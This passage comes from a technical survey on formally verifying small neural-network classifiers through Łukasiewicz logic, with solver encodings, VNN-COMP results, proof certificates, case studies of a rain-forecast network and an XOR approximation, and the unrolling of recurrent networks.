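If k = 0, the constraints force z = x + y. If k = 1, they force z = 1 and x + y ≥ 1. For x = 0.9 and y = 0.6, only k = 1 is possible, because k = 0 would require z = 1.5, and z cannot exceed 1. Reiner Hähnle introduced reductions of this kind in 1994. Lapenta and Napolitano, in *Computational complexity of satisfiability problems in Łukasiewicz logic*, use one for a more general problem, in which some formulas must hold and the goal is to maximize the total weight of the others that are satisfied. With a network's side conditions as the compulsory formulas, this method could find an input that meets as many of several requirements as possible.

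MILP solvers first let k take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and if it has no solution, neither does the original. But it is less precise because when x + y = 1, its inequalities allow every z from 1/2 to 1, although the correct value is 1. If the solver finds a solution with k strictly between 0 and 1, it splits the problem into one with k = 0 and one with k = 1, and repeats the process for each.

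### Counting the case splits

Many connectives in a verification problem need no split, because the formulas they form must have the value 1. If x and y are the values of φ and ψ, a premise φ ↔ ψ becomes the equation x = y, φ → ψ becomes x ≤ y, and φ ⊕ ψ becomes x + y ≥ 1. A program that expands every abbreviation into ¬ and ⊕ creates four splits for each bi-implication and one for each implication.

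The function x/3 from the section on fractional weights shows the difference. Its side conditions are:

- Z_{1/3} ↔ ¬(Z_{1/3} ⊕ Z_{1/3}), with one split for the ⊕
- Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ↔ X, with two splits
- Z → Z_{1/3}, with none

That makes three splits and eight combinations. Expanding the two bi-implications and the implication would add nine splits, for a total of 4,096 combinations. Even the first three splits are unnecessary, because z is at most 1/3 and neither sum of copies of Z can exceed 1. A direct encoding would need only the equation 3z = x.

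The count below is for the robustness entailment of the running classifier, with threshold 3/4 and perturbations of up to 1/8. A multiple such as 7Z_{1/8} counts as one sum with one cap.

| Part of the problem | Splits in the logic | Splits in a direct encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the network | 6 | 6 |
| Perturbations of both inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Constants | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 6 |

The network takes the same amount of work whether it is encoded in the logic or directly. For each perturbed input, the logic needs three splits, two for the cut-offs in Xi ⊕ Pi and Xi ⊖ Pi and one for the choice of direction. A direct encoding only requires x′i − xi to lie between −1/8 and 1/8, without any splits.

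One can write the perturbation with fewer splits in the logic too. The premises ¬X′i ⊕ Xi ⊕ Z_{1/8} and ¬Xi ⊕ X′i ⊕ Z_{1/8} both have the value 1 exactly when x′i and xi differ by at most 1/8. Each premise is a sum that must reach 1, so neither needs a split, and the variables Pi are no longer needed. If a preprocessing step also replaces the constants with numbers, the two routes need the same number of splits for this classifier.

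Formulas with fractional weights are harder to simplify. In 64-bit format, 0.1 has the denominator 2⁵⁵, and defining Z_{1/b} for it takes a chain of 54 doublings, each of which may require a case split. Doubling also makes the relaxed MILP problem very imprecise. If x and y both equal d, the relaxed inequalities for x ⊕ y allow every value from d to 2d, up to the cap. After nine doublings of 0.001, the correct value is 0.512, but the relaxation allows everything from 0.001 to 0.512. The solver then has to split cases or tighten the bounds to recover a value that a direct encoding would compute with one multiplication.

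### Tests of solvers for the logic

Bofill and colleagues tested SMT and MILP solvers on random clauses, each with a fixed number of variables and negated variables. Problems were easy when there were few clauses per variable, and almost all satisfiable, or many, and almost all unsatisfiable. The hardest problems lay in between, where about half were satisfiable. Verification problems may also be hardest near the largest perturbation that a network tolerates, which is where a binary search makes most of its solver calls. But a network's formulas have much more structure than random clauses, so this is only a guess.

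Preto, Manyà and Finger addressed this gap in 2023 with *Benchmarking Łukasiewicz logic solvers with properties of neural networks*, which tests existing solvers on problems that encode such properties. They built the formulas with the region-by-region translation, so their results are a poor guide to how solvers would perform on formulas from the polynomial-size translation of November 2026. Preto and Finger leave testing solvers on the new formulas to future work, so no one has yet measured how long a solver takes on, say, a network with 500 hidden neurons. They also suggest trying approximate reasoning methods for the logic, which run in polynomial time but would make verification incomplete.

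### Tools that work on the network directly

Among the direct tools, Marabou is the most similar to the logical method. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), it combines SMT solving with linear programming and handles ReLU by case splitting and relaxation. The user supplies a network and a property, and Marabou generates the constraints itself.

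α,β-CROWN relies more heavily on bounds. If a neuron's weighted sum s can only lie between −1 and 1, then ReLU(s) is at most (s + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. In the running classifier, this gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The bound proves, without splitting into cases, that the score never exceeds 1. Bounding the two neurons separately would only give an upper bound of 2. α,β-CROWN passes linear bounds of this kind through all layers of a network, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits into cases only if the result is still too weak. It runs on a graphics processor and handles many cases at once.

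The relaxed MILP encoding of X1 ⊖ X2 gives the same bound, (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. So good bounds are possible in the logic, at least for small whole-number weights. But a general solver for the logic receives a long list of formulas that no longer shows the layers, and it has no procedure for passing bounds from one layer to the next.

Results from the annual VNN-COMP competition indicate how much the direct tools have progressed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen tools from eleven teams, up from eight in 2025. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The table shows some of the results.

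| Tool | Main method | Problems solved | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, then case splits | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | several kinds of bounds, MILP, case splits | 3,108 | none |
| PyRAT | geometric enclosures, then case splits | 2,679 | none |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | search for counterexamples, then linear bounds | 1,551 | 14 |

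α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, and the benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. SuperSimple's result is more telling for the comparison with logic. This deliberately minimal tool never splits a case, yet it solved 46% of the problems. Good bounds and a quick search for counterexamples do much of the work, and a solver that only sorts through the cases of ⊕ would have neither.

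Marabou didn't compete in 2026, and none of the thirteen tools uses Łukasiewicz logic. No one appears to have published a test that runs a Łukasiewicz solver and a direct verifier on the same problems. The ACAS Xu benchmark would be one suitable set of problems, once its inputs and outputs were rescaled to [0,1]. It consists of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, which makes them smaller than the largest networks that Preto and Finger translated. Until someone runs such a test, the competition results make it hard to argue for the logical route on grounds of speed.

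Its better argument is that one language describes both the network and the property. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties, could not express linear relations between inputs and outputs, or properties that involve several copies of a network. Some benchmark designers worked around this by changing the network. In one benchmark, they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, so that a property of the outputs could also refer to the inputs. Łukasiewicz logic can express such properties directly, as in the robustness entailment.

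This advantage is shrinking because VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one property. The competition has already included a monotonicity benchmark that uses it. The logic still offers axioms that can simplify formulas before solving and a proof system in which every valid formula has a derivation. Whether these help a solver in practice is unknown.

### Networks with two-valued weights

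For binarised networks, whose weights and hidden values are −1 or +1, classical logic is enough. Each neuron compares a sum of such numbers with a threshold, so it only has to count. Suppose a neuron has the weights +1, +1 and −1 and outputs +1 when its sum is positive. If "true" stands for +1, the output Y is true exactly when at least two of X1, X2 and ¬X3 are true. Six clauses express this:

- ¬Y ∨ X1 ∨ X2, ¬Y ∨ X1 ∨ ¬X3 and ¬Y ∨ X2 ∨ ¬X3
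- Y ∨ ¬X1 ∨ ¬X2, Y ∨ ¬X1 ∨ X3 and Y ∨ ¬X2 ∨ X3

If Y is true, the first three clauses allow at most one of the three conditions to fail. If Y is false, the other three allow at most one to hold. For neurons with many inputs, auxiliary variables that store a running count keep the number of clauses manageable. A SAT solver can then decide properties of the whole network, and the encoding involves no fractions or rounding.

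The restriction can reduce accuracy. VNN-COMP includes three binarised networks that recognise traffic signs. Two contain some real-valued parameters and reach 96.5% and 95.3% accuracy on German signs. The third has only binary parameters and reaches 81.5%, but it also uses smaller images, which may explain part of the difference.

*Logic gate neural networks are good for verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplications in a network with Boolean logic gates. Such a network is already close to a circuit, so translating it into clauses is routine.

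### Checking the solver's answer

Solvers are large programs and contain bugs. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way. The incorrect answers at VNN-COMP show that the problem is real, although the count includes missing or badly formatted counterexamples. The tool Agate alone had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer blames part of its poor result on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

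The competition therefore includes problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas of classical logic into ReLU networks, each of which can reach a certain output exactly when its formula is satisfiable. SoundnessBench uses problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Such tests can expose a faulty solver but can't confirm its answer on a new problem.

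A certificate can. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that records every case split, with a short proof at the end of each branch that its linear constraints contradict each other. Suppose we want to prove that the running classifier never scores 3/4 or more if both inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The tree has one split, between x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ x1. In the first branch, the score is x1 − x2, and the constraints include:

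- x1 − x2 ≥ 0.75
- −x1 ≥ −0.8
- x2 ≥ 0.2

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.15, which is false. The other branch works the same way with the inputs swapped. In general, the certificate for a branch lists a non-negative multiplier for each inequality, here 1, 1 and 1, so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints of this kind have no solution.

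Finding the multipliers may be laborious, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time for a check grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions throughout, so the check doesn't depend on the solver's code or rounding. The number of branches can still make checking slow, since Marabou's proof trees can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

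SAT solvers, which can verify binarised networks, have a similar and more mature system of certificates. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) illustrates it with four clauses that can't all be true: x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y. The certificate first derives x from the first two clauses. It then derives a contradiction, because x and the third clause force y to be true, which makes the fourth clause false. Each step lists the clauses it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search. This keeps the checker simple enough to verify formally.

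Certificates become more valuable as AI systems write more of the solvers, because a valid certificate establishes a result regardless of who or what wrote the solver. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second at VNN-COMP without a recorded error. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but its organisers name making them compulsory as a long-term goal.

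The same certificates would work for Łukasiewicz encodings, because fixing the case of every ⊕ also leaves linear constraints. But they would certify only the answer about the formulas, so one would also have to check the program that translated the network into them. Direct verification doesn't need this step in this form.

### Exact and floating-point arithmetic

A correct proof about exact numbers may still fail for the network as it runs on a computer, because computers round after nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds the weighted inputs. The effect is usually tiny, but it can move a score from 0.5 to just below 0.5 and change a Yes to a No.

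Rounding also affects verifiers. α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, so its bounds may be slightly off. According to its developers, PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both be correct, if one tool proved the exact property and another refuted the relaxed one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so no verdict in a borderline case holds for every implementation.

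On the logical route, SMT solvers for linear arithmetic, such as Yices, normally compute with exact fractions. Most MILP solvers instead use floating-point numbers and accept small violations of the constraints, typically around one millionth. An exact encoding of the stored weight 0.1 needs the constant 1/2⁵⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷), which such a solver can't distinguish from 0. Doubling this constant 54 times then magnifies the error. A MILP solver's answer for an exact encoding of trained weights is therefore unreliable without a separate check in exact arithmetic.

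Even with exact solving, the formulas differ from the deployed network, and any rounding of weights during translation adds to the difference. A margin can cover both. If we replace the conclusion of the robustness entailment with 51Z_{1/100} → φ′, a proof guarantees a perturbed score of at least 0.51. The deployed network then still outputs Yes as long as its score is within 0.01 of the exact value for the formulas. Showing that it stays within 0.01 requires a separate error analysis. The threshold for the original score also needs a margin, because the deployed network may compute 3/4 when the exact score is slightly lower.

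## What has been verified for binary classifiers

The published results in Łukasiewicz logic cover two trained classifiers, both very small networks. One forecasts rain in Australia from four inputs, and the other learned the "exclusive or" of two inputs. The formulas for the rain network describe it exactly, but the formulas for the "exclusive or" network describe an approximation fitted to a sample of its outputs, so they prove less about the network itself.

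### The rain network

Preto trained the rain network on about ten years of daily weather records from several Australian cities. It predicts whether it will rain tomorrow from four facts about today:

- x1, the rainfall
- x2, the humidity at 3 p.m.
- x3, the air pressure at 9 a.m.
- x4, which is 1 if it rained today and 0 if it didn't

The first three measurements need rescaling to fit between 0 and 1. A measurement m becomes (m − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values in the training data. If the recorded pressures ran from 980 to 1,040 hectopascals, for example, a reading of 1,010 would become 0.5.

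The network has a single hidden layer of four ReLU neurons and an output neuron whose activation function is the truncated identity. Each ReLU neuron has two possible states and the output neuron has three, which gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 regions. Preto used the region-by-region translation and confirmed by exhaustive search that the regions have the lattice property. *Proving properties of binary classification neural networks via Łukasiewicz logic* uses the same forecasting task as its case study.

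Preto first looked for the highest score the network can reach. Binary search gave 17/32 (about 0.531) with a precision of 2⁻⁵ and 275/512 (about 0.537) with 2⁻¹⁰, so the true maximum lies between 0.5371 and 0.5381.

If we read the score as a probability, the network never predicts more than a 54% chance of rain, however wet and humid the day is. A warning system with a 60% threshold would therefore never issue a warning. Running the network on past records might have suggested this limit, but the proof also covers combinations of weather that aren't in the records.

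A low maximum score casts doubt on the probabilities, but it doesn't make the Yes and No answers wrong, since they depend only on whether the score reaches 1/2. One could check the probabilities against the records by counting how often rain followed when the score was above 0.53. If it followed 80% of the time, those scores would be far too low.

### Safe perturbations for the rain network

All Yes answers score between 0.5 and 0.5381, so Preto had to choose robustness thresholds in this narrow range. The binary searches used a precision of 1/32. Each search stops only when the next larger step has failed, which explains the last column of the table.

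| Original score at least | Largest perturbation proved safe | Smallest perturbation that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/32 |
| 51/102 | 0 | 1/32 |
| 0.52 | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| 0.53 | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| 17/32 (0.53125) | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| 275/512 (about 0.5371) | 1/16 | 3/32 |

The 0 in the first row was predictable, because no classifier that gives both answers is robust at the threshold 1/2. The row shows only that the rain network gives both answers.

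The threshold 51/102 is probably a misprint. It equals 1/2, so the second row repeats the first, and the next two thresholds in the thesis are 52/100 and 53/100. Preto may have meant 51/100. If the program used 51/100, the second row shows that inputs scoring 0.51 can lose their class under a perturbation of 1/32. If it used 51/102, the row adds nothing. The source code is public, so someone could check which value the program used.

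The last row has the largest safe perturbation but covers very few inputs. No score reaches 0.5381, so a threshold of 0.5371 leaves only inputs that score within about 0.001 of the maximum. The row for 0.52 is more useful because it covers a larger share of the Yes answers. Inputs that score between 0.5 and 0.52 have no guarantee at this precision, unless the second row is actually for 0.51 and a finer search finds a smaller safe perturbation.

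### From the unit cube to real weather

A perturbation of 1/32 means 1/32 of the range in the training data, which can be a small change for one measurement and a large one for another. Suppose the records ran from 0 to 100% humidity, from 980 to 1,040 hectopascals and from 0 to 320 millimetres of rain. Then 1/32 would be about 3 percentage points of humidity, 2 hectopascals of pressure and 10 millimetres of rain. Ten millimetres is the difference between a dry day and a wet one, and far more than the usual error of a rain gauge. A single extreme storm in the records can widen the range this much. The encoding could easily use a separate bound for each input, because each perturbation variable Pi has its own premise.

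The fourth input is always 0 or 1 in reality, but the formulas let it take any value in between. They also allow impossible combinations, such as heavy rainfall on a day recorded as having no rain. Real weather therefore fills only part of the four-dimensional unit cube that the solver searches.

A proof about the whole cube also holds for every part of it, so real weather can't score above 0.5381, and the perturbations proved safe are safe for real days. But the input that reaches 0.5371 may describe a day that could never occur, and so may the inputs behind the failures in the table. For real weather, the maximum score could therefore be lower and the safe perturbations larger.

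Extra premises can exclude some of the impossible inputs. The formula

X4 ∨ ¬X4

has the value 1 only if x4 is 0 or 1. Similarly, if r/s is the rescaled rainfall above which a day counts as rainy, the formula

(X1 → rZ_{1/s}) ∨ X4

requires either that the rainfall is at most r/s or that x4 is 1. For robustness, the perturbed input needs the same premises. With them, no perturbation below 1 can change x4 at all, so a wrong entry for "rained today" would need a check of its own. Preto's encoding of robustness doesn't include such premises. They also can't capture everything, since no short list of formulas describes which combinations of humidity and pressure actually occur.

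A day can also fall outside the cube if any measurement is below the minimum or above the maximum in the training data. A record storm, for example, would have a rescaled rainfall above 1. The proofs don't cover such a day unless the system caps the value at 1 before passing it to the network.

### Two months for four hidden neurons

Building the formulas for the rain network took less than a second, but checking robustness took up to two months. Preto ran the checks with the solver Yices on a shared machine with two 2.4 GHz processors. He attributed the long checking times to a lack of suitable techniques for deciding entailment in the logic. Building the formulas was not the bottleneck for larger functions either, as the same program took about 86 seconds on average for artificial functions with nine inputs and 512 box-shaped regions.

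The network itself is too small to explain the two months. Because the 48 regions are known, one could check robustness without the logic by solving a linear program for each of the 48 × 48 = 2,304 ordered pairs of regions. Each program would find the lowest score that an input in the second region can have while lying near an input in the first region that meets the threshold. The network is robust if none of these minimum scores is below 1/2. Each program has only eight variables, four for each input, so an ordinary computer should solve all of them in seconds.

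The solver had a much harder task because this structure isn't explicit in the formula. The formula is a maximum of 48 minima and appears twice in the robustness entailment, which adds many case splits. A solver that doesn't recognise the regions may examine a huge number of combinations that describe no region. The two months are therefore evidence about this encoding and this solver in 2021, but only weak evidence of how hard it is to verify a network with four hidden neurons.

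### An approximation of the "exclusive or" network

In the second case study, Lobo and colleagues trained a network with two inputs on the "exclusive or" task, evaluated it at 250 random points and fitted a piecewise linear function to the results. They then translated this function, rather than the network's weights, into formulas. João Lobo's undergraduate thesis, *A study on linear piece wise approximation of Neural Networks* (Pevidor, 2022), gives a longer account of the experiment.

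The fitting algorithm takes the points in a fixed order, divides them into groups of consecutive points, and fits a plane to each group by least squares. It adds a fixed penalty C to the total squared error for each group, so an extra group is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than C. Without the penalty, the algorithm could reduce the error to almost nothing by using a separate plane for every few points.

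There are 2²⁴⁹ ways to divide 250 ordered points into consecutive groups, but the algorithm doesn't need to try them all. The best division of the first j points consists of a last group, from point i to point j, and the best division of the first i − 1 points. The algorithm therefore works through the points in order and stores the lowest cost so far:

OPT(j) = the minimum over i of err(i, j) + OPT(i − 1) + C.

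Here err(i, j) is the squared error of the best plane for points i to j. Only 31,375 such groups exist.

The result depends heavily on the order of the points. Lobo and colleagues first sorted them by x1, so that each group filled a vertical strip of the unit square. The running example, the classifier |x1 − x2|, shows why this works badly. Near x1 = 0.5, its score falls from 0.5 to 0 as x2 rises from 0 to 0.5, then returns to 0.5 as x2 rises to 1. A single plane can't fit both the fall and the rise, so the error stays large until the groups are tiny.

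With the trained network, the algorithm again produced as many pieces as possible, each fitted to the minimum number of points, and the solver could not handle the resulting formulas. If each plane was fitted to three points, there would have been about 83 strips, not counting the regions needed to join them.

Sorting the points by x1 − x2 solved the problem. The groups then form bands parallel to the diagonal of the square, and three planes were enough. For |x1 − x2|, two would be enough, one on each side of the diagonal. However, Pevidor knew the function beforehand and chose this order to steer the algorithm towards the pieces one would pick by looking at the graph. The order can't be chosen this way for a network with ten inputs, and the paper leaves finding a good one to future work.

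### Closing the gaps with triangles

Neighbouring planes may not meet, and the algorithm assigns no plane to the space between the last point of one group and the first point of the next. Because formulas can express only continuous functions, Lobo and colleagues filled each gap with two triangles.

Suppose one plane covers x1 ≤ 0.3 and the next covers x1 ≥ 0.5. The gap is a rectangle, and a line from (0.3, 0) to (0.5, 1) divides it into two triangles. Each triangle gets the plane that matches the neighbouring pieces at its three corners. Along the edge x1 = 0.3, for example, the triangle's plane and the first plane agree at both ends. Both are linear, so they agree everywhere in between.

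The complete approximation has seven regions, made up of three pieces from the fitted planes and four triangles that fill the two gaps between them. The translation program confirmed that these regions have the lattice property.

This repair becomes computationally demanding with more inputs, because triangles must be replaced by their higher-dimensional counterparts, called simplices. According to Lobo and colleagues, two inputs need two triangles, while seven would need at least 1,175 simplices.

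### What the solver proved about the approximation

The solver found that the approximation reaches each of the scores 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For inputs that score at least 3/4, it gave these results:

| Perturbation of each input | Answer Yes is robust |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 | yes |
| 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5 | no |

Four of the 17 checks, those for the scores 0.1 and 0.9 and for the perturbations 0.25 and 0.3, imply the results of the other 13. The two perturbation checks show that the largest safe perturbation for the approximation is at least 0.25 and below 0.3. Lobo and colleagues conclude that the network outputs every value between 0 and 1, but the checks don't cover scores below 0.1 or above 0.9.

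More importantly, all 17 results are about the approximation. Applying them to the network would require a bound on the difference between the two functions over the whole square, which the study doesn't give. Least squares keeps the total error small at the sampled points but doesn't limit the error elsewhere.

Fitting a function to random points can fail for the spike network from the beginning, whose output is 0 except on an interval of length 0.002. The probability that 250 random points all miss this interval is 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%. The fitted function would then be 0 everywhere, and a solver would correctly prove that the approximation never answers Yes, even though the network answers Yes at x = 0.505.

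Errors can also produce false alarms. When 250 points are sorted by x1 − x2, which ranges from −1 to 1, neighbours are less than 0.01 apart on average. If two neighbouring planes differ by 0.1 across such a narrow gap, the triangles between them are very steep, and an entailment could fail because of a slope that the network doesn't have.

Running the network on the solver's counterexample would show whether the failure at 0.3 is real. No such quick test exists for the success at 0.25. If we knew the two functions never differ by more than δ, we could allow for the difference with margins, as with rounding errors. For δ = 0.05, a proof that every input scoring at least 0.70 still scores at least 0.55 after the perturbation would show that the network itself is robust at 3/4.

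Finding δ is also a verification problem, but sampling can help if we know how steep both functions can be. For a ReLU–TId network, the exact translations avoid this problem. Approximation is more attractive for networks that no formula can represent exactly or that have too many regions. In their July 2026 overview, Preto and Finger still describe approximation as little explored.

### Gaps in the published record

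No published study appears to have used Łukasiewicz logic to verify a large classifier or an image classifier. In their overview, Preto and Finger describe larger real-world networks as a goal for the translation they were then planning. They published that translation in November 2026 but didn't use it to decide any property. Their statement that verification has proved feasible for some networks refers to earlier work with the region-by-region encoding.

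The recent papers by Leandro, Heiman and colleagues and Leuştean and Macovei don't fill the gap because they have other aims.

Moving to images would require more than a faster solver. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, compared with four for the rain network. A digit classifier has ten outputs, whereas the published encodings of reachability and robustness assume one. Almost every point in the 784-dimensional cube is an image of random noise. A global proof would have to cover all of these images, and a counterexample made of noise would be weak evidence of how the network classifies photographs or handwriting. Checking local robustness around real images avoids this problem, but neither case study tested it.

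Both studies also tested robustness only for the answer Yes. For a rain forecast, robustness for No may matter just as much, since a wrong No leaves people without an umbrella. The satisfiability test for the answer No could check it with the same formulas for the network.

The rain network would be a good first test for the polynomial-size encoding. It has only four hidden neurons and one output neuron to translate, so the new formulas would not need a maximum over 48 regions. The expected answers are known, except for the doubtful row for 51/102. Running the old and new formulas through the same solver on the same machine would show how much of the two months was due to the encoding.

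## Encoding a recurrent network for sequences of fixed length

The rain network makes its forecast from a single day's measurements. A feedforward network with seven times as many inputs could use a whole week, but it would accept only seven-day records. A recurrent network reads the days one after another and passes some numbers from each step to the next as memory. For a sequence of known length, we can write out all the steps as one feedforward network, which the logic can represent.

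### Simple recurrent networks

Jeffrey Elman introduced the simple recurrent network, also known as the Elman network, in 1990. It has one hidden layer, and at step t it computes

- h_t = g(Wx_t + Uh_{t−1})
- y_t = f(Vh_t)

Here x_t is the list of inputs at step t, h_t is the list of hidden values and y_t is the list of outputs. The matrix W holds the weights for the current inputs, U the weights for the previous hidden values and V the weights of the output layer. The activation functions g and f act on each entry separately. The first step has no previous hidden values, so all entries of h_0 are set to 0. The matrices are the same at every step, so one trained network can process sequences of different lengths.

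Preto gives text classification as an example. Each word enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word, and each output is a score for a topic such as sports or technology. The output y_t classifies the first t words, so the last output classifies the whole text.

### One copy of the hidden layer for each step

Preto restricts the inputs to [0,1] and the weights to rational numbers, and uses the truncated identity for both g and f. All hidden values then stay between 0 and 1, so every neuron computes a truncated linear function of truth values. For a sequence of k steps, the construction works as follows:

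1. Represent each hidden neuron once, by a formula with side conditions. Its variables stand for the current inputs and the previous hidden values. Represent the output neuron in the same way.
2. Make k copies of the hidden layer's formulas and side conditions, with new variables in each copy.
3. In the first copy, set the variables for the previous hidden values to 0.
4. In every later copy, use bi-implications to set these variables to the hidden values from the copy before.
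5. Link the output neuron's variables to the hidden values from the last copy.

This procedure, called unrolling, represents the last output as a function of all the inputs in the sequence. Each sequence length needs its own encoding. The equations above have no biases, but the same steps work for neurons with biases because the encoding of truncated linear functions allows them.

As in the robustness encoding, each copy needs its own auxiliary variables as well as its own input variables. For example, if two steps shared a variable Z that stands for half of the first input, a proof would cover only sequences in which both steps have the same first input. With separate variables, every sequence has a satisfying valuation, for the same reason as in a feedforward network.

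### A network with two hidden units

Preto's example has two inputs per step, a_t and b_t, two hidden values, m_t and n_t, and one output:

- m_t = TId(m_{t−1} − b_t)
- n_t = TId(n_{t−1} + a_t/2)
- y_t = TId(m_t + n_t)

For two steps, the output formula is M2 ⊕ N2. With capital letters for the corresponding variables, the side conditions are:

- M0 ↔ **0** and N0 ↔ **0**, which clear the memory
- M1 ↔ M0 ⊖ B1 and N1 ↔ N0 ⊕ Z1, for the first step
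- M2 ↔ M1 ⊖ B2 and N2 ↔ N1 ⊕ Z2, for the second step
- A1 ↔ Z1 ⊕ Z1, Z1 → C1 and C1 ↔ ¬C1, which make Z1 half of A1
- A2 ↔ Z2 ⊕ Z2, Z2 → C2 and C2 ↔ ¬C2, which make Z2 half of A2

The bold **0** abbreviates X ⊙ ¬X, which has the value 0 under every valuation. For the input vectors (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2), the side conditions force these values:

| Step | Inputs | Half of the first input | First hidden value | Second hidden value |
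|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.2 | max(0, 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.3 | max(0, 0 − 0.2) = 0 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |

The output is 0 ⊕ 0.5 = 0.5.

The first hidden value is 0 for every sequence, because it starts at 0 and the network only ever subtracts from it. The second hidden value never decreases. After k steps, the output is therefore

min(1, (a_1 + … + a_k)/2).

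At each step, the network adds half of the first input to a running total, up to a maximum of 1. It ignores the second input and the order of the sequence. It would be a poor text classifier, but its formula is simple enough that we can work out its properties by hand.

### Small changes add up

Suppose we read the last output as a score, with 1/2 or more meaning Yes, and test robustness for scores of at least 3/4. The output after one step is at most 1/2, so the entailment for k = 1 is vacuously valid, and the test becomes meaningful only from k = 2.

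A score of at least 3/4 means that the first inputs add up to at least 3/2. If each input may change by at most ε, the sum can fall by at most kε. The answer stays Yes as long as the sum is at least 1, so every perturbation with kε ≤ 1/2 is safe. Larger ones are not. If all first inputs equal 3/(2k), the score is exactly 3/4, and lowering each of them by slightly more than 1/(2k) brings the score below 1/2. The largest safe perturbation is therefore

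ε = 1/(2k).

For two steps, the bound is 1/4. Two inputs of 0.75 can both fall to 0.5, which still gives a score of 0.5, but if both fall to 0.49, the answer is No. For 100 steps, the bound is only 0.005.

The guarantee shrinks because the influence of earlier inputs never fades in this network. If we change the second hidden neuron to TId(n_{t−1}/2 + a_t/2), each step halves the influence of everything before it. Perturbations of ε then lower the score by at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + …, which is always less than ε. A perturbation of 1/4 is safe for this version at every length, because a score of at least 3/4 can't drop below 1/2.

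The bound also depends on how we describe the perturbation. For the original network, we could limit the total change to the first inputs instead of the change at each step. If P1, …, Pk stand for the sizes of these changes, the premise

P1 ⊕ … ⊕ Pk → Z_{1/2}

allows them to add up to at most 1/2. With this premise, the answer Yes is robust for every length from k = 2, since the sum of the first inputs can't fall from 3/2 to below 1. A limit on the total suits a fault that affects a few readings. A sensor that reads slightly too low throughout changes every step, and for such a sensor 1/(2k) is the right bound.

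### What each further step costs

In the example, each step adds three side conditions for halving the first input and two for the hidden values. Two more side conditions clear the memory, so a sequence of k steps needs 5k + 2 side conditions. It also needs 6k + 2 variables.

| Steps | Side conditions | Variables | Largest safe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 52 | 62 | 1/20 |
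| 50 | 252 | 302 | 1/100 |
| 100 | 502 | 602 | 1/200 |

Sharing one variable for the constant 1/2 across all the copies would remove one side condition and one variable for every step after the first. Each step adds the hidden layer's side conditions and one link per hidden neuron, so the number of formulas grows linearly with the length of the sequence. Checking robustness requires two complete encodings because it involves comparing two sequences.

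The links keep this growth linear because they avoid copying formulas from step to step. With 16 fully connected hidden neurons, substituting formulas instead would put 16⁷ (about 268 million) copies of first-step formulas into each neuron's eighth-step formula.

The solver's search can still grow exponentially. Computing the hidden values and the output in the example takes 2k + 1 connectives that may need a case split, even if the solver recognises each Z as exactly half of its input. For ten steps, that makes 2²¹ combinations, or about two million. Simple bounds leave only 8 of the 21 splits, because the first hidden value is always 0, the sum for the second can't exceed 1 before the third step, and the sum for the output never exceeds 1. A trained network with dense connections would rarely simplify this much.

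*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) makes the same point about unrolling in general. Unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1)·n neurons. Verification becomes exponentially harder as the network grows, so it is infeasible for long sequences.

### Extending the construction to ReLU

Preto's construction requires the truncated identity in the hidden layer, but many recurrent networks use ReLU there, whose values can exceed 1 and may grow from step to step. In November 2026, Preto and Finger solved this for feedforward networks by dividing each neuron's value by its maximum. They don't apply the method to recurrent networks, but it also works for them once the number of steps is fixed, because the unrolled network is feedforward.

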